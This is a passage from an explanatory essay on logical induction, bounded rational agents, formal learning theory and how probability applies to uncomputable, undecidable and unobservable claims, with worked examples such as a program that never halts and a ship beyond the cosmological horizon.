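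*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the method as an answer to logical uncertainty.

### Prices and traders

The method works like a stock market. As in de Finetti's account, the reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it trades a share worth £1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover outputs more and more consequences of some axioms. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

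A trader is a program designed to profit from the prices. Each day it calculates how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It must write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

On any given day, most shares have not yet paid out, so Garrabrant and colleagues value them using plausible worlds. A plausible world assigns true or false to every statement, consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits the market.

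Suppose the reasoner always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50p, and the theorem prover published it on day 10. A trader who bought one share a day would risk at most £5 by then and gain 50p every day afterwards.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20p and ten of B at 30p cost £5. Once the theorem prover outputs "A or B", these shares are worth at least £10 in every plausible world.

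De Finetti thought a rational person should avoid any set of bets that is certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can offer such a set, so only someone who knew all of mathematics could always avoid them. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to efficient programs that bet against it.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single firm. On day n it goes through these steps:

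1. Take the first n traders on a list of all of them. Give each a range of budgets, and shrink any order that could make it lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
2. Add up the orders, with less weight for traders further down the list and for larger budgets.
3. Search for prices at which the firm gains at most £1/2^n from that day's trades, whichever statements are true.

For example, suppose one trader wants to buy 0.6 − p shares of a statement at price p, and another wants to buy 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. If their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, the firm's order is 0.35 − 0.75p. At a price of about 0.47, this order is zero, so the firm makes no trade and no profit.

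With many statements, suitable prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose we adjust each price by adding the number of shares the firm wants to buy, then move any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. If the orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost £1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain.

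Garrabrant and colleagues require traders' orders to change continuously with price. Otherwise, a trader could buy a statement like "my price today is below 50p" at any price below 50p and sell it at 50p or above, leaving no price at which the market balanced. With continuous orders, the prices of such statements approach 50p.

The firm's total gain is less than £1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. If some trader exploited the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while the budgets would limit its total losses on all the other traders to £2. The firm would then gain without limit, which contradicts the £1 limit, so no trader can exploit the market.

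### What happens to the prices

Each statement's price converges. If a price kept moving from below 40p to above 60p and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20p each time. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement the axioms refute.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, a logical inductor's price for it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50p, another for 25p, another for 12.5p and so on, for less than £1 in total. Some plausible world would always make the statement true, and the trader's shares would be worth ever more in that world. The price can't approach £1 either, because a trader could make the same kind of gain by selling. A logical inductor may briefly price such a statement at zero, but the price will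 rise again, whereas a Bayesian's prior of zero stays at zero.

A logical inductor's prices can also reflect patterns before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a program can quickly write down a new theorem every day, but the proofs get longer so fast that the theorem prover falls further behind. The price of day n's theorem on day n still tends to £1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these theorems cheaply and waiting for the proofs. If a list of statements looks random to efficient traders, the prices tend to the proportion that are true. The price of "this remote decimal digit of π is a 7" would therefore tend to 10p, if nobody can efficiently predict the digits.

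### A program that never halts

Let q be a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that q never halts. If they prove only true statements, they can't prove that q halts either.

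Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For each n, "q does not halt within f(n) steps" is a theorem, because running q for f(n) steps would prove it. The statement is also quick to write down, so its price on day n tends to £1 as n grows. The algorithm that sets the prices is computable, so f(n) could even far exceed the number of steps the reasoner has run by day n.

The price of "q never halts", however, must settle somewhere between 0 and 1. If it settles at 70 per cent, the probabilities might look like this:

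| Claim about q | On some late day n | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| It does not halt within f(n) steps | 99.9% | 100% |
| It never halts | 70% | 70% |
| It halts, but only after more than f(n) steps | 29.9% | 30% |

The reasoner stops expecting q to halt within any computable time limit but never becomes certain that q will run forever. It therefore gives different probabilities to "q never halts" and "q does not halt within the resources I have", while Goertzel's equation would treat such claims as the same.

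The 30 per cent never disappears because the theorem prover never publishes anything that rules out q halting after a "non-standard" number of steps. The axioms of arithmetic hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in systems with additional non-standard numbers, each larger than every ordinary number. In some of these systems, q halts after a non-standard number of steps. When Dai and Goertzel discussed a box that was right about programs up to some size, its probability of being right about every program was the limit of its probabilities for each size. The same reasoning would give "q never halts" a probability of 1, but it doesn't allow for non-standard numbers of steps.

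Someone who trusts the axioms could add "q never halts" as a new axiom, and its price would then tend to £1. But the enlarged set of axioms, if consistent, could not prove that a program searching it for a contradiction never halts.

A much simpler method, which Schmidhuber's machines can use, is to answer "never halts" until a program halts. This is eventually right about every program. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both become certain of every true "never halts" claim and have beliefs that obey the laws of probability in the limit. The simple method would also be wrong about slow programs for a very long time. If an efficient method produces a new program each day and all of them eventually halt, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to their halting without waiting for them to finish.

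### Bets on claims that nobody can settle

A defender of Goertzel could reply that the 30 per cent never affects a bet that anyone settles. Shares in "q halts" and "q never halts" will never pay out. People can settle a bet on whether q halts within f(n) steps, but the reasoner's forecast for this tends to the correct answer.

This reply is correct about q. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a statement consistent with the axioms gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. We could therefore condition on the false statement "q halts". The new reasoner becomes certain that q will halt, but it also learns not to expect this within f(n) steps, since the enlarged axioms still prove, for each n, that q doesn't halt that soon. In the long run, we can't use bets on whether q halts within f(n) steps to distinguish this reasoner from one who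 is certain that q never halts.

Even while the question is unsettled, the prices of "q halts" and "q never halts" must add up to £1 in the limit, or a trader could profit as in the example of A and B. De Finetti's tickets for and against a true oracle had no such constraint, because each paid only when somebody settled the question. In this market, a trader's gains count if they appear in the plausible worlds, even if no money ever changes hands. Someone who cares only about actual payments could reject that rule.

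Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, suggest a contract that, for the claim "q never halts", gives the buyer £1 immediately and requires the buyer to return it if q ever halts. Someone who buys this contract for 70p is 30p ahead from the first day and loses only if q halts. A reasoner who doesn't expect q to halt within any foreseeable time should be willing to pay nearly £1, even if its probability for "q never halts" is 70 per cent. Under this contract, the two claims have almost the same price, as Goertzel wanted.

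Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also criticise logical induction for not linking claims about particular numbers to claims about all numbers the way probability theory would. For example, it does not link "not within f(n) steps" to "never". Their approach extends to claims that no finite record could prove or refute, such as "this program halts on every input". In a bet on this claim, the seller chooses some inputs, the buyer chooses a time limit, and they run the program. The buyer gets £1 if it halts on all the chosen inputs in time. The price therefore depends on whether the buyer can find a long enough time limit, not just on whether one exists.

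### Back to the black box

A logical inductor can also learn from observations. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and let each stand for one bit of data. The limiting prices act as a prior over data. This prior dominates the universal prior, so its total log loss never exceeds the universal prior's by more than a fixed number of bits.

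The universal prior does not dominate the limiting prices in return. Some endless strings of bits label every statement of arithmetic true or false in a way consistent with the axioms. The limiting prices give a positive probability to the data being such a string. The universal prior gives this zero probability, because no program fed random bits has a positive chance of printing one.

The theorem behind this result also applies to the aliens' box. Let bₙ be 1 if the box says that program n halts, and consider the claims "bₙ is 1 if and only if program n halts", one for each n. A program can list these claims, and they are consistent with the axioms. For any such list, the limiting probability that all the claims are true is greater than zero. A computable reasoner can therefore treat "the box is a true oracle" as a serious hypothesis. Dai wanted a reasoner that could do this, and the guardian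 could not. The correct infinite record of answers may still have probability zero, because the reasoner remains unsure about programs like q.

### Why nobody can use it directly

These guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, leave the other days unchanged, and still have a logical inductor.

No program can calculate how long to wait either. Suppose a program could take any provable statement and any distance from £1, and give a day after which the statement's price would stay within that distance. We could then find out whether a statement was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was ever too far from £1 after the given day. If the statement had no proof, its price would settle below £1 and eventually fail one of these checks. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed, which is impossible because no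 program can determine in general which statements of arithmetic are provable.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. It finds prices by trying one set after another, and testing a set of prices for 100 statements can mean checking 2^100 combinations of true and false. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The reasoner also can't concentrate on a question someone wants answered.

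Garrabrant and colleagues present logical induction as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff induction, and suggest testing practical versions with simpler traders. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, training them against bettors with limited computing power who look for inconsistencies in the models' probabilities.

### Judging choices instead of beliefs

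A reasoner that needs to act might not need probabilities for every statement. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge a reasoner by its choices. In each round, the reasoner picks one of several options, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

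The agent considers a list of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its recommendations and found that the rewards fell short of its promises by an ever-growing total.

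Suppose the agent can choose between a known amount x and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. The hypothesis "take x, and expect x" always predicts its reward correctly, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, "take the bet, and expect 0.49" earns slightly more on average than it predicts, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same is true of 0.499 and so on, so the estimate must be at least the larger of x and 1/2. To earn that much on average, the agent has to take the bet when x is below 1/2 and take x when it is above. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, this earns an average of 0.6 per round, compared with 0.5 for always taking x or always betting.

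Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. In round n, hypothesis i also receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²). The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. An agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit generally needs slightly more time than that limit.

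An agent could instead use a logical inductor to estimate the reward from each option and choose the highest, but the estimates may be poor for options the agent never takes. Suppose an agent can take 50p or open a box that contains £1 if the agent's program takes the 50p, and nothing otherwise. An agent that could work out everything about its own program would always find that the option it didn't choose was better. A rational agent in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense learns to take the 50p, because taking it always gives the reward predicted by the hypothesis that recommends it, and the box is always empty when the agent opens it. An agent using a logical inductor could also avoid the problem by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require random choices.

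They also prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, it will average at least that much in the long run. In Dai's busy-beaver game, a player who always bets on 1 gets 1/2^100 per round, so the agent would average at least that much, although its total could fall further and further behind that player's.

The theory assigns no probability to "q never halts". It also couldn't include a bet that paid only if that claim was true, because the agent has to receive its reward at the end of the round.

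## Whether uncomputable and unverifiable claims should be treated alike

Nobody will ever collect on a bet that q never halts, that the aliens' box is a true oracle, or that no program could produce the data from some experiment. But finite evidence and the axioms of probability bear on these claims in different ways, so they don't all belong in one category of things nobody will ever know.

### What a growing record can establish

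Formal learning theory studies which questions a growing body of observations can answer. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold started it in the 1960s. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, give its basic definitions, which apply to an observer who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time. A claim about the sequence is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, the observer eventually has a record that would be impossible if it were false. It is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, the observer eventually has a record that would be impossible if it were true. For someone watching an unknown program run, "it will halt" is verifiable and "it will never halt" is only refutable.

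Some claims can be neither verified nor refuted by any finite record. Suppose the scientists test the box forever, and consider the claim that they will catch it in only finitely many mistakes. They could believe this claim except on days when they catch a new mistake. They will then eventually believe it for good if it is true, and never settle on believing it if it is false. Learning theorists say that this policy verifies the claim *in the limit*, although the scientists never find out that they have seen the last mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer.

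The encyclopedia also gives a theorem on when this kind of success is possible. Given a numbered list of rival claims, exactly one of which is true, some method will always settle on the true one if and only if each claim amounts to a series of refutable claims joined by "or". "Only finitely many mistakes" is such a claim, because it means no mistakes, or at most one, or at most two, and so on.

The claim that the data have a program of at most 20 bits is refutable but not verifiable. There are 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 bits, so at most that many endless sequences make the claim true. If the data are not one of these sequences, they differ from each of them somewhere, and a long enough record rules them all out. For coin tosses this usually happens quickly. Each sequence has a 1 in 2^41 chance of matching the first 41 tosses, so the chance that any of them still fits is less than one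 in a million. The claim can't be verified, because any record that fits it could continue in a way that none of these programs produces. The same reasoning works for any limit L on the program's length.

To claim that the data are computable is to claim that some program, of any length, generates them. No finite record can verify or refute this, because any record could continue with endless 0s, which would make the whole sequence computable, or with the digits of Chaitin's Omega, which would make it uncomputable.

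"Computable" means that the data have a program of at most 1 bit, or at most 2 bits, and so on, and each of these claims is refutable. A method can therefore verify computability in the limit. Given a complete list of the computable sequences, the observer finds, at each step, the first sequence that fits the data so far. The verdict is "computable" if this is the same sequence as at the previous step, and "unsure" otherwise. The search eventually stops moving down the list if and only if the data are computable.

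No method that reads a sequence digit by digit can always settle on the right verdict about whether the sequence is computable. If someone had such a method, an opponent could feed it 0s until the verdict was "computable", then the digits of Omega until the verdict was "uncomputable", then 0s again, and so on. The verdict would have to change each time, because the method must be right about a sequence that continues with 0s forever and about one that continues with the digits of Omega. So the verdict on the opponent's sequence would never settle, even though that sequence is either computable or not.

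| Claim | Can a finite record verify it? | Can a finite record refute it? | When some method settles on the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientists will catch the box in a mistake | Yes | No | Always |
| They will never catch it in a mistake | No | Yes | Always |
| They will catch it in only finitely many mistakes | No | No | If the claim is true |
| The data have a program of at most 20 bits | No | Yes | Always |
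| The data are computable | No | No | If the claim is true |
| The data are uncomputable | No | No | If the claim is false |

The method for "computable" needs the complete list of computable sequences, which no program can produce, and no other program can do the method's job. Suppose a program settled on "computable" for all computable data and for no other data. Every finite record has uncomputable continuations, so any record can be extended to a point where the program does not answer "computable". A second program could search for such an extension, print it, and repeat from there forever. Its output would be a computable sequence on which the first program never settled, contradicting the assumption. In Dai's thread, Marchal mentioned a related theorem, that no machine can eventually find a correct program for every computable sequence.

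These definitions require a record that would be impossible if the claim were false. That is too strict when chance is involved, because even a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Genin and Kelly therefore also call a statistical claim verifiable if, for any chance of wrongly accepting it that the observer will tolerate, there is a test that stays within that limit and, if the claim is true, will almost certainly recognise it given enough data. "The box is right about more than 99 per cent of questions drawn at random" is verifiable in this sense. A box right about 99 per cent or fewer would have at most one chance in 23,000 of answering a thousand questions correctly in a row. "The box is right about exactly 99 per cent" is only refutable, because a box right about 99.0001 per cent could produce the same results for a very long time.

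### The two sides of Goertzel's equation

Goertzel gave "uncomputable" and "uncomputable within resources I" the same probability because he thought no evidence the mind could comprehend would distinguish them. Suppose that a reasoner with resources I can run programs of up to L bits. Data can refute the claim that some program of up to L bits produces the data, and so can verify that none does, but can never verify that no program of any length does. A record that contradicts every program of up to L bits therefore establishes that the data are uncomputable within resources I, but leaves open whether they are uncomputable.

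Goertzel could reply that the mind also has to recognise such a record, which may need more resources than it has. There are more than 10^77 programs of up to 256 bits, so a reasoner that could run any one of them could never try them all, and secure generators show that there may be no faster method. The reasoner would also have to set a time limit, because it can't rule out a program that hasn't produced any output just by waiting.

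This reply is fair when the reasoner asks about everything it could possibly compute, but not when it asks about somewhat smaller budgets. Suppose it can carry out 10^15 steps. Running every program of up to 20 bits for 100 million steps takes about 2 × 10^14 steps, so it can check whether any of them produces the data within that time. As its computers improved, it could verify that the data were uncomputable within the resources it had ten years earlier, but it still could not verify the unrestricted claim that the data are uncomputable.

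Recognising a contradiction sometimes takes an oracle. The claim that every yes-or-no answer in the box's endless record is correct is refutable by definition, since any wrong record differs from the correct one at some point. But the scientists may never discover that the box wrongly answered "stops" about a program that runs for ever. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, study theories that fix every observation in advance. They prove that if each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, a program can reliably refute such a theory only if some program can also make its predictions.

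They also prove that this isn't true when an observation can have infinitely many outcomes. For example, suppose the box has to give the exact number of steps after which each program stops, or 0 if the program never stops. The scientists can now catch every wrong answer if they wait long enough. They run the program for the number of steps given or, if the answer is 0, keep running it in case it stops. Yet no program can predict the correct answers. This method depends on the box giving each number all at once. If it printed a number one digit at a time, it might never finish, and the scientists would never have a complete number to check.

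### Whether forecasts fix everything else

A claim that no record can verify may still have a definite probability, because the reasoner's other probabilities may determine it. A finite-horizon event is one that a fixed number of observations will settle, such as "at least three of the first ten bits are 1s". If a reasoner can forecast every next bit, those forecasts determine a probability for every finite-horizon event.

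Countable additivity, the axiom that de Finetti rejected, requires that for any numbered list of mutually exclusive events, even an endless one, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their probabilities. A theorem of Constantin Carathéodory shows that once the finite-horizon events have consistent probabilities, there is exactly one countably additive way to extend those probabilities to all the events that can be built from finite-horizon events with "not" and with "or" over numbered lists.

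"The data are computable" is one of these events, since it means that the data are the first sequence on the list of computable sequences, or the second, and so on. To calculate its probability, we find the limit of the probability of each computable sequence's first n bits as n grows, then add up these limits. For a reasoner who expects fair coin tosses, every limit is zero, so this reasoner must be certain that the data are uncomputable.

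Suppose another reasoner gives a probability of 1/2 to an endless run of 0s and 1/2 to fair coin tosses. This reasoner must give a probability of 1/2 to the claim that the data are uncomputable. If the first 20 bits are all 0s, that probability falls to about one in a million. For this reasoner, the claim is also nearly equivalent to "there is a 1 among the first 20 bits", because the prior probability that exactly one of them is true is about one in two million. So a short record can make the reasoner almost certain about the claim, even though no record can verify it.

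De Finetti accepted only *finite* additivity, which requires probabilities to add up for finite lists of mutually exclusive events. One of his reasons was that people should be free to imagine a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but some number is certain to win. Countable additivity rules this out, because an endless list of zeros adds up to zero.

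Without countable additivity, forecasts no longer determine the probability that the data are uncomputable. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, give an example that also works with a fair coin. A reasoner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will eventually replace the coin with one that only ever produces 0s. The reasoner has no idea when, and gives zero probability to its happening by the tenth toss, by the millionth, or by any other particular toss. This reasoner and one who expects a fair coin for ever will make the same forecasts:

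| | Fair coin for ever | 50% chance of an eventual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The next toss is a 1 | 50% | 50% |
| The first 20 tosses are all 0s | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| There will be infinitely many 1s | 100% | 50% |
| The data are uncomputable | 100% | 50% |

The last row follows because a program can print any finite record followed by endless 0s. No sequence of tosses will change either reasoner's figures in the last two rows.

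Pomatto and colleagues also prove a more general result about any set of sequences that can be defined from finite-horizon events and includes at least one continuation of every finite record. A finitely additive reasoner can give such a set a probability of 1 without changing any forecast. The computable sequences form such a set, and so do the uncomputable ones. Whatever its forecasts, such a reasoner can therefore give any probability from 0 to 1 to the claim that the data are computable.

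This freedom can make Goertzel's equation hold. Suppose a reasoner gives 50 per cent to a simple pattern, 20 per cent to a pattern whose program is too slow to run, and 30 per cent to coin tosses. With countable additivity, the equation fails, because the probability of "uncomputable" is 30 per cent and that of "uncomputable within resources I" is 50 per cent. A follower of de Finetti could replace the hypothesis "the slow pattern for ever" with "the slow pattern until some unknown step, then coin tosses", and give zero probability to the change happening by any particular step. Both sides of the equation would then be 50 per cent, without changing any forecast.

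But the equation still gives "computable but infeasible" a probability of zero. This is awkward for someone with a proof that the data come from a slow program, such as one that records who wins from each position in a generalised version of chess. They would have to expect the program to be right at every step anyone could name, while being certain that it will eventually be wrong.

Giving up countable additivity also has general disadvantages. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people accept it and agree about which events have probability zero, they can both be certain that their opinions about all events will converge as data accumulate. The two reasoners in the table never converge. Pomatto and colleagues add that exposing a bluffing expert becomes impossible. Suppose a test gives any expert who sincerely reports an opinion at least a 95 per cent chance of passing,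 according to that opinion. If experts may report any finitely additive opinion, someone who knows nothing can choose a report at random in a way that makes their probability of passing as close to 95 per cent as they like, whatever the data turn out to be. Some tests can't be gamed like this if experts may report only opinions that are sure to converge with compatible ones.

These results favour opinions that converge rather than countable additivity itself, since Pomatto and colleagues construct opinions that violate countable additivity and still have the convergence property.

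### A ship beyond the horizon

Even countable additivity doesn't help with claims that are not about the data. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a fast enough ship could cross what cosmologists call a horizon, and no signal it sent afterwards would ever reach Earth. The claim "The ship still exists a year after crossing the horizon" can't be built from claims about observations on Earth, so forecasts of those observations don't determine its probability.

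Around 1990 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to reason about claims like this. They used two numbers that mathematicians had already defined:

inner probability of A = the highest probability of any event that implies A

outer probability of A = the lowest probability of any event that A implies

Both definitions consider only events to which the reasoner has already given a probability. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the ship will reach the horizon intact, and a 10 per cent chance that people on Earth will see it break up first. If the ship still exists a year after crossing, it must have reached the horizon intact, so the claim's outer probability is 0.9. Nothing that people on Earth could see would guarantee that the ship still exists, so the claim's inner probability is 0.

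Suppose the reasoner also gives a probability of 99 per cent to laws of physics under which any ship that crosses intact lasts at least another year, and treats whether those laws hold as independent of whether the ship crosses intact. "The ship crosses intact and these laws hold" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and implies that the ship still exists, so the range narrows from 0–90 per cent to 89.1–90 per cent.

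The same method applies to the claim "the data are uncomputable". If only finite-horizon events have probabilities, the claim's probability can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, because every possible record is compatible with both the claim and its denial. Countable additivity reduces this range to a single number, but it doesn't narrow the range for the ship.

Whether the range should narrow at all depends on whether the reasoner can give a probability to laws that also apply beyond the horizon. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, argues that it can. He imagines sending a photon so far into empty space that no one can interact with it anymore. He thinks it would be silly to believe that the photon vanishes at that point, because the laws of physics, which people believe because they are simple and have passed many tests, imply that it continues to exist. Yudkowsky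 calls this belief in the "implied invisible". Believing without any reason that the photon had hit a speck of dust on the way would be belief in an "additional invisible", and he recommends leaving the probabilities of such things at their prior values.

The rival theory is that the usual laws hold everywhere we can observe and that things vanish beyond that. Both theories predict the same observations, so evidence can't change the odds the prior gave them. Yudkowsky relies on a prior that favours short descriptions. If it takes 20 extra bits to say that things vanish beyond the horizon, the prior makes that theory about a million times less probable. Under this kind of prior, a theory's probability depends only on the length of its laws, however many things they describe, so including the ship doesn't make a theory less probable.

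The universal prior supports this argument only if its programs are theories about the world. As a forecasting method, it adds up the weights of all programs that print the same observations, whether or not their calculations include a distant ship. Other priors might favour the rival theory. Schmidhuber's speed prior, for example, penalises long calculations, and a program could save time by no longer calculating what happens to a ship that will never affect the output.

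A verificationist would deny that a claim about the ship can be right or wrong. The logical empiricists of the 1920s and 1930s held that a claim about the world has meaning only if people could verify it by observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict version, on which a finite number of observation statements must imply the claim. No finite number of observations implies a general law of physics, so the strict version would make those laws meaningless too. If verificationists relax the rule to allow well-tested laws, they need a reason to reject what those laws imply about the ship. They could restrict each law to the observable region, which would leave every forecast on Earth unchanged. Learning theory doesn't settle this dispute, because it classifies claims by how far evidence can settle them, not by whether they have meaning.

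Yudkowsky's later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* discusses a more lenient test of meaning, under which a claim must be about things one can reach by tracing causes and effects. People on Earth could see the shipyard, and they know from experience that shipyards produce ships, so they can refer to the ship after it has gone, even though nothing it does will ever affect them.

An agnostic accepts that the claim is true or false but declines to give it a single probability. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, argues that single probabilities represent ignorance poorly. A probability of 1/2 for heads seems reasonable if we know a coin is fair, but is harder to justify if we don't know its bias. For the ship, an agnostic who gives no probability to laws beyond the horizon would keep the whole range from 0 to 90 per cent.

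These positions can lead to different decisions. Yudkowsky asks whether people should launch a colony ship that will cross the horizon before it arrives. Suppose the colony would support a million people, and the same money could support a thousand people on Earth. If every life counts equally, the launch is worthwhile when the colony's chance of success is more than one in a thousand. Someone who puts the ship's chance of survival between 89.1 and 90 per cent, and is reasonably confident in the colonists, would launch it. An agnostic whose range is 0 to 90 per cent would need a further rule to decide. If that rule were to judge each option by its worst case, the agnostic would spend the money on Earth.

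A person who cared only about their own future observations could ignore the question. But people often care about things they won't observe, such as what happens to their children after they die. And they have to decide about the launch while they can still affect the ship.

Yudkowsky admits that his rule about invisible things can fail in theory. He imagines demons who will torture 3↑↑↑3 people, somewhere nobody can check, if anyone says a certain word. Even a tiny probability of this could outweigh everything else, because the number of victims is so large. He couldn't think of a case where the rule fails in practice.

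The ship also creates a problem for the detectability principle. Suppose the colonists can take either a true oracle or an ordinary box that is right about every program anyone on Earth will ever ask about. Nobody on Earth could tell the two apart, but the colonists' descendants might ask about longer programs and get wrong answers from the ordinary box. If the person loading the ship cares about those descendants, the choice can depend on how probable it is that a given box is a true oracle, not just on forecasts of what people on Earth will see.

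The table compares these claims with undecidable ones, which a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. Different logical inductors can converge to different probabilities for the same undecidable claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What evidence can do | What fixes the probability | Whether a decision can turn on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | No program within a given budget produces the data | Verify it, if the reasoner can afford to try every program in the budget | Proofs and trial runs where they are available, and otherwise the prior | Yes, for example when someone chooses an encryption method |
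| Uncomputable | No program at all produces the data | Neither verify nor refute it | Forecasts, if the reasoner accepts countable additivity; with finite additivity alone, they leave it open | Only through forecasts of finite stretches of data, including data that other people will see |
| Undecidable | q never halts | Refute it if q halts; no proof from the axioms can settle it | The reasoner's method of pricing unproved statements | Only through whether q halts within some time limit |
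| Unobservable | The ship still exists | Test the laws that imply it, but not the claim itself | The prior over laws; without one, there is only a range | Yes, if the decision-maker cares about the people on board |
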